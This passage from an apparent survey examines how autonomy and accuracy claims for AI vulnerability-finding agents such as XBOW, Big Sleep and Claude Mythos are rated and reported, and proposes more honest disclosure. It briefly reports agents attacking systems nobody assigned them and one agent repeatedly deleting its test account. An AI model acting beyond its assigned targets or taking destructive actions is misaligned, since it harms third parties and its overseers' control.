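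A system can be rated no higher than A4 if a person chose the target, and no higher than A3 if a person helped during the task. In Doyensec's test of XBOW's product on Fider, the testers had to block parts of the site to stop the agent from deleting its account again, so that run was A3 at best. The Photoview run, which needed no such help, could count as A4.

The A5 results come from agents that attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating exploited previously unknown flaws in other organisations' systems.

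Correctness has its own scale, based on the share of delivered results that hold up:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C0 | Most results don't hold up, so the autonomy level doesn't count |
| C1 | Most hold up, but each is still worth checking |
| C2 | They hold up as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if nobody has published an expert rate |
| C3 | The same as C2, on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years |

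A result gets evidence grade E1 if only the organisation that built the system has reported it. It gets E2 if the report includes details that others can check, such as named targets, advisories or logs, and E3 if an independent party has confirmed the result.

These ratings are approximate. C1 covers everything from just over half to nearly nine in ten, and when two of the survey's authors rated the same results, they agreed on the autonomy level 88% of the time.

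### Does a check at the end lower the level?

Lbath and colleagues say that checking a system's results afterwards doesn't make the system less autonomous, because the checker is measuring correctness, not doing the system's work. Some rule like this is necessary. Without one, a system would count as less autonomous whenever somebody verified its results, including when a maintainer triaged them.

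XBOW's 2025 campaign is rated A4 and C1, because 72% of the 886 decided reports described real flaws. But the programmes judged only the findings that XBOW's staff had let through, so the 72% depends partly on the staff's screening. The C1 rating therefore describes the agent and the staff together, and only the A4 rating describes the agent alone.

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, objected more broadly soon after XBOW's announcement. Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist, argued that a later review still keeps a human in the loop, and that anyone with a veto is part of the system making the decision. The paper has its own scale from 0 to 5 and puts XBOW at 3 to 4. Level 5 on that scale requires an AI to handle every security task in all conditions, so XBOW would have missed it even if nobody had reviewed a single report. (Mayoral-Vilches's company builds a competing tool, which the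 paper describes as aiming for Level 4.)

Mayoral-Vilches also treats the staff review as a sign that the agent needed a human safeguard. That inference is too strong, because HackerOne would have required the review even if the agent had made no mistakes.

A defender of the A4 rating can reply that the agent still completed each accepted finding alone if staff only discarded findings and didn't repair any.

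The reply holds for finding flaws but not for validating them, and Lbath and colleagues rate XBOW A4 for both tasks. Validation includes rejecting false candidates. If XBOW's validators passed a false finding and an employee rejected it, the employee did part of the validation.

The reply doesn't justify the C1 rating either. If XBOW's staff rejected more than 396 false findings, most of what the agent delivered to them was wrong. The agent would then be at C0, however impressive the accepted findings were. It would also lose its A4, because an autonomy level on this scale counts only with at least a C1.

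Two more general scales consider approval when rating an agent's autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the fourth, the user approves consequential actions, and at the fifth, the user can only watch the agent or switch it off. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, has a separate class for agents whose consequential actions need explicit confirmation. It classifies each case by the authority the agent exercised, not by the most the product is supposed to be able to do.

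If sending a report is the consequential action, XBOW's agent needed approval to take it. The version of Big Sleep whose V8 bugs go into Chrome's tracker automatically apparently doesn't need approval. Needing approval to send reports is compatible with an A4 for finding flaws, because Lbath and colleagues don't include sending reports. It is accurate to say that XBOW's agent found flaws without help but couldn't submit them without a person's approval.

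*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the question of how to prevent meaningless approvals at its fourth level. An agent would belong at that level whether its reviewer approved everything or rejected nine findings in ten.

### Rating the output before anyone filters it

Both sides could accept rating the agent on what it delivered before anyone discarded any findings. XBOW could have logged every finding that its validators passed and counted as errors the false ones that staff rejected. The staff's check would then have measured correctness, as Lbath and colleagues assume in their rule. The objection would also no longer apply, because the staff's skill would not improve the score.

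Lbath and colleagues already have figures of this kind for other systems. They rate Claude Mythos Preview at C3 partly because outside firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings, a figure that counts the firms' rejections against the model. Those 1,752 may not be typical of all its findings. Their C2 for models that anyone can download is based on the 94.5% that Galea Curmi and Wilde measured, which the model achieved with its own filter. XBOW's 72% comes from findings that people had already filtered, so the three percentages aren't comparable.

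The survey's appendix acknowledges that XBOW's staff reviewed the reports. Without XBOW's result, the date for A4 in finding and validating flaws moves from June to August 2025. Accepting only E2 and E3 evidence has the same effect, since XBOW's result is E1. The August result came from a system that searches Android apps for flaws, and 97% of the flaws it reported were confirmed.

XBOW is the first A4 system only if one accepts its own account and a precision figure that its staff helped to produce. The two months matter to XBOW but little to the history of the field.

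### What a claim should state

The table lists what a reader needs to know about a campaign, with an invented example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Targets searched, and who chose them | 40 image libraries, chosen by engineers |
| Model and settings | Model version, prompt, tools and number of runs |
| Candidates | 900, after merging repeats |
| Number reviewed, and how selected | 200, at random |
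| Number rejected, and why | 120: nobody could reproduce 70, no attacker could reach 30, and 20 were already known |
| Repairs | Engineers built 8 proofs that the system had failed to produce |
| Who wrote the reports | The system drafted all 80 and engineers edited them |
| Who rated severity | Engineers, who lowered 25 of the system's ratings |
| Reviewers' time | 60 hours |
| Recipients' verdicts | 52 accepted, 14 duplicates of real flaws, 14 not vulnerabilities |
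| Fixes released | 31 |
| Date of the count | 1 March |

The company behind this campaign could truthfully advertise 80 reports with a precision of about 83% (66 of 80). But by the table's figures, precision before review was 43%, because the 66 flaws plus the 20 known ones make 86 real flaws among the 200 reviewed candidates. Since the 200 were a random sample, about 390 of the 900 candidates are probably real. On the scale of Lbath and colleagues, the campaign would be C1 after review. Before review it would be C0, unless the reviewers wrongly rejected at least 15 real flaws. The 8 repaired proofs count as A3 work whatever the precision.

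Lbath and colleagues advise finders to publish how many targets and reports each result comes from. That covers only two of these items, and the number of targets can itself be ambiguous. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic had pointed the model at 281 open-source projects by 22 May 2026, whereas Anthropic said it had scanned more than 1,000. The 281 may be the number of projects that had received reports, as the 680 on Anthropic's November dashboard is. The number of findings per target will be very different depending on which figure a reader uses.

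A claim should also make clear what it counts. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find flaws in mobile apps, separates four layers of evidence: runs that triggered an automatic test, runs that the researchers could attribute to a finding, findings that a person had triaged, and findings that a maintainer or a public record had confirmed. In the app for audiobookshelf, an audiobook server, 19 runs triggered the test, but they involved only three vulnerabilities, one of which accounted for 18 of the runs. Both "19 successful attacks" and "three vulnerabilities" would accurately describe this result.

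A severity rating needs to be reported with the name of whoever assigned it. The Open Source Security Foundation's guide *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) warns in a heading that AI tools "Will Over-Inflate Severity". Help Net Security compared Mythos's ratings with later ones for 27 flaws that had CVE numbers. Mythos had rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating. In one case, Mythos described an attacker taking control of other users' workflows in Temporal, a program that coordinates long-running tasks. Temporal's maintainers rated the flaw low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Anthropic's dashboard handles this well by listing the ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer separately.

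The reported cost of finding a flaw depends on how many runs are counted. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a run costing under $50. They add that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings.

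Dates matter because procedures change. In the same April announcement, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were manually validating every report before Anthropic sent it, and promised to announce any change to the process in advance. By 22 May Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without an outside check, so anyone quoting the April description in June would have been wrong about most of its reports.

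### Publishing prompts and settings

In the Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!*, Barbero argues that an AI-assisted report should include the prompt. Maintainers at the foundation, which hosts open-source projects, have traditionally asked reporters for the steps that reproduce a flaw. Barbero thinks those steps are no longer enough, because a polished report can omit failed attempts and present guesses as facts. The prompt shows whether someone asked the model for exploitable flaws or for anything that sounded alarming.

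Barbero also wants reporters to state:

- the model and its version
- how much context they gave it
- which version of the code it examined
- which tools it could use
- how many runs and retries it took
- whether anyone verified the finding independently of the model's reasoning

The number of runs may be more useful than the prompt. A language model can give a different answer each time, so the same prompt may not reproduce the finding. In Heelan's o3 experiment, a maintainer who saw only the prompt and one successful report would not have known about the 92 runs that missed the flaw.

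A prompt does not prove that a flaw is real, but a maintainer with a working proof of concept can confirm a crash without knowing how anyone found it. The prompt and settings mainly help people judge the AI system, so a public claim about its abilities should include them even if a particular maintainer doesn't need them.

### Four expressions that mislead

Readers take "fully automated" to describe a whole campaign when it describes only one step. XBOW applied the phrase to its "findings", but in the same post it described the campaign as "just XBOW, running on its own", which leaves out what people did before and after the search. A writer can avoid this by naming the step the system completed.

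A claim that AI found flaws "without human intervention" needs to specify where the period without intervention starts and ends. Carlini and colleagues specify the start: they write that Mythos found almost all its flaws without intervention "after an initial prompt". Before that prompt, people had built software that ran each program in isolation and gave each agent a different file to focus on. After the search, another Mythos agent filtered out real but unimportant bugs, and people reviewed findings before Anthropic reported them. These steps don't make the sentence false, but a reader could easily think it covers the whole process.

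Qualifiers also get lost as a claim spreads. When Google announced Big Sleep's 20 flaws, TechRadar reported that the agent worked unaided and that an expert reviewed its reports. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* left out the expert. Open Source For You ran the headline *Without Human Input, Google’s Big Sleep Finds 20 Open Source Vulnerabilities*, although its article says that a human analyst reviewed and verified the reports before submission.

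A result described as "validated" may have been checked by ordinary software, a language model, an outside security firm or the recipient's staff. "A browser ran the script" and "the maintainer accepted the report" are more informative because they identify the validator.

Using the word "discovered" can credit the wrong party. Google Project Zero (2024) described the SQLite flaw as "discovered by the Big Sleep agent", and in the next sentence wrote "We discovered the vulnerability". Both wordings are reasonable because the agent found the flaw in a search that the team had set up. The choice of whom to credit matters more for Heelan's second flaw, because Heelan had to recognise it among o3's bad reports.

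The word also suggests that the flaw is real and new. In April, when contractors had manually reviewed 198 reports, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had "identified thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities". They said they couldn't be certain of the severity, and that the contractors had agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of the 198. But most of the thousands were still candidates. As for novelty, attackers already knew about the SQLite flaw credited to Big Sleep in 2025.

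### Three claims rewritten

XBOW wrote that it had submitted nearly 1,060 vulnerabilities and that "all findings were fully automated", though its security team reviewed them first. An accurate version would be:

XBOW's agent found and tested possible flaws in websites on HackerOne. By June 2025, the company's staff had reviewed its findings and submitted about 1,060 reports. Of the 886 reports with a decision, programmes had accepted 433 and marked 208 as duplicates. XBOW has not published how many findings its staff rejected or corrected.

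Google's statement about Big Sleep was more careful than many of the headlines, and mainly needs a note of what is missing:

> In August 2025, Google said that its Big Sleep agent had found and reproduced 20 flaws in open-source software, and that a human expert had reviewed them before Google reported them. Google did not say how many other findings the expert rejected, or who chose the software and rated the flaws' severity.

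Anthropic's dashboard gives most of the necessary numbers, but its summary says that the company has "disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 open source projects". A more accurate version would be:

> By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had sent 680 open-source projects 5,087 reports of possible vulnerabilities found by Claude. Outside firms had confirmed 1,862 of these findings before Anthropic reported them, and the other 3,225 were sent without that check. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of Claude's 37,966 candidates and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real bugs, including some that were already known or that maintainers were unlikely to fix. The reviewed candidates may not be a random sample.

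The rewritten claims are longer and less exciting, but each still describes a substantial achievement. A writer with room for only one sentence should keep the first sentence of the rewritten claim.

### Reasons for withholding the numbers

Companies have a strong reason to withhold the location of an unpatched flaw, its proof and sometimes the name of the project. Carlini and colleagues wrote that more than 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have been irresponsible. Even a total can be risky if it concerns one small product, because attackers who read that it has "twelve unfixed critical flaws" know where to look.

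The risk of helping attackers is a poor reason to withhold totals for a large campaign. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that staff rejected 500 findings across hundreds of websites, and most of those findings presumably weren't real flaws. Anthropic publishes such totals on its dashboard while thousands of flaws remain unfixed.

The time needed for review justifies omitting some numbers more than others. Reviewing a random sample of 300 unreviewed candidates would take about 90 hours at Doyensec's figure of 18 minutes each, and probably longer for complicated memory errors. Reviewers would spend some of that time on minor bugs instead of urgent ones, so a small team could reasonably decide not to measure the precision of its whole backlog.

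Counting rejections takes almost no extra work if reviewers record each decision as they make it, since choosing a reason from a short list takes a few seconds. Reconstructing the numbers a year later is harder, so a company that plans to make a public claim should start logging decisions before the search for vulnerabilities begins.

Competition is probably the main practical reason companies withhold their rejection rates, though they seldom say so. A company that admits rejecting 80% of its system's findings may lose customers to a rival that rejected 95% and didn't disclose it. Publishing also lets critics check a company's claims. VulnCheck could question Anthropic's true-positive rate because Anthropic had published the rate and a ledger to compare it with. Nobody can check XBOW's rejected findings this way.

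That puts honest companies at a disadvantage, but secrecy harms their customers and the maintainers. A customer can't tell whether a product works alone or depends on staff who may not be available for the next test. Platforms could reduce the disadvantage by asking everyone for the same numbers. HackerOne already requires people to confirm a hackbot's findings before submission, so it could also require operators to state how many findings those people rejected.

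Prompts are harder to disclose, because a good one may have taken months to develop and would help competitors directly. Barbero doesn't think reporters should treat them as proprietary. A reasonable compromise would be to give the prompt privately to the maintainer assessing the report and publicly state the model, the tools and the number of runs.

When a number is missing, an auditor should write "not published" instead of assuming it is zero. For XBOW's 2025 campaign, the entry would read "finding flaws, A4 according to the company (E1); precision 72% after staff review; precision before review not published."
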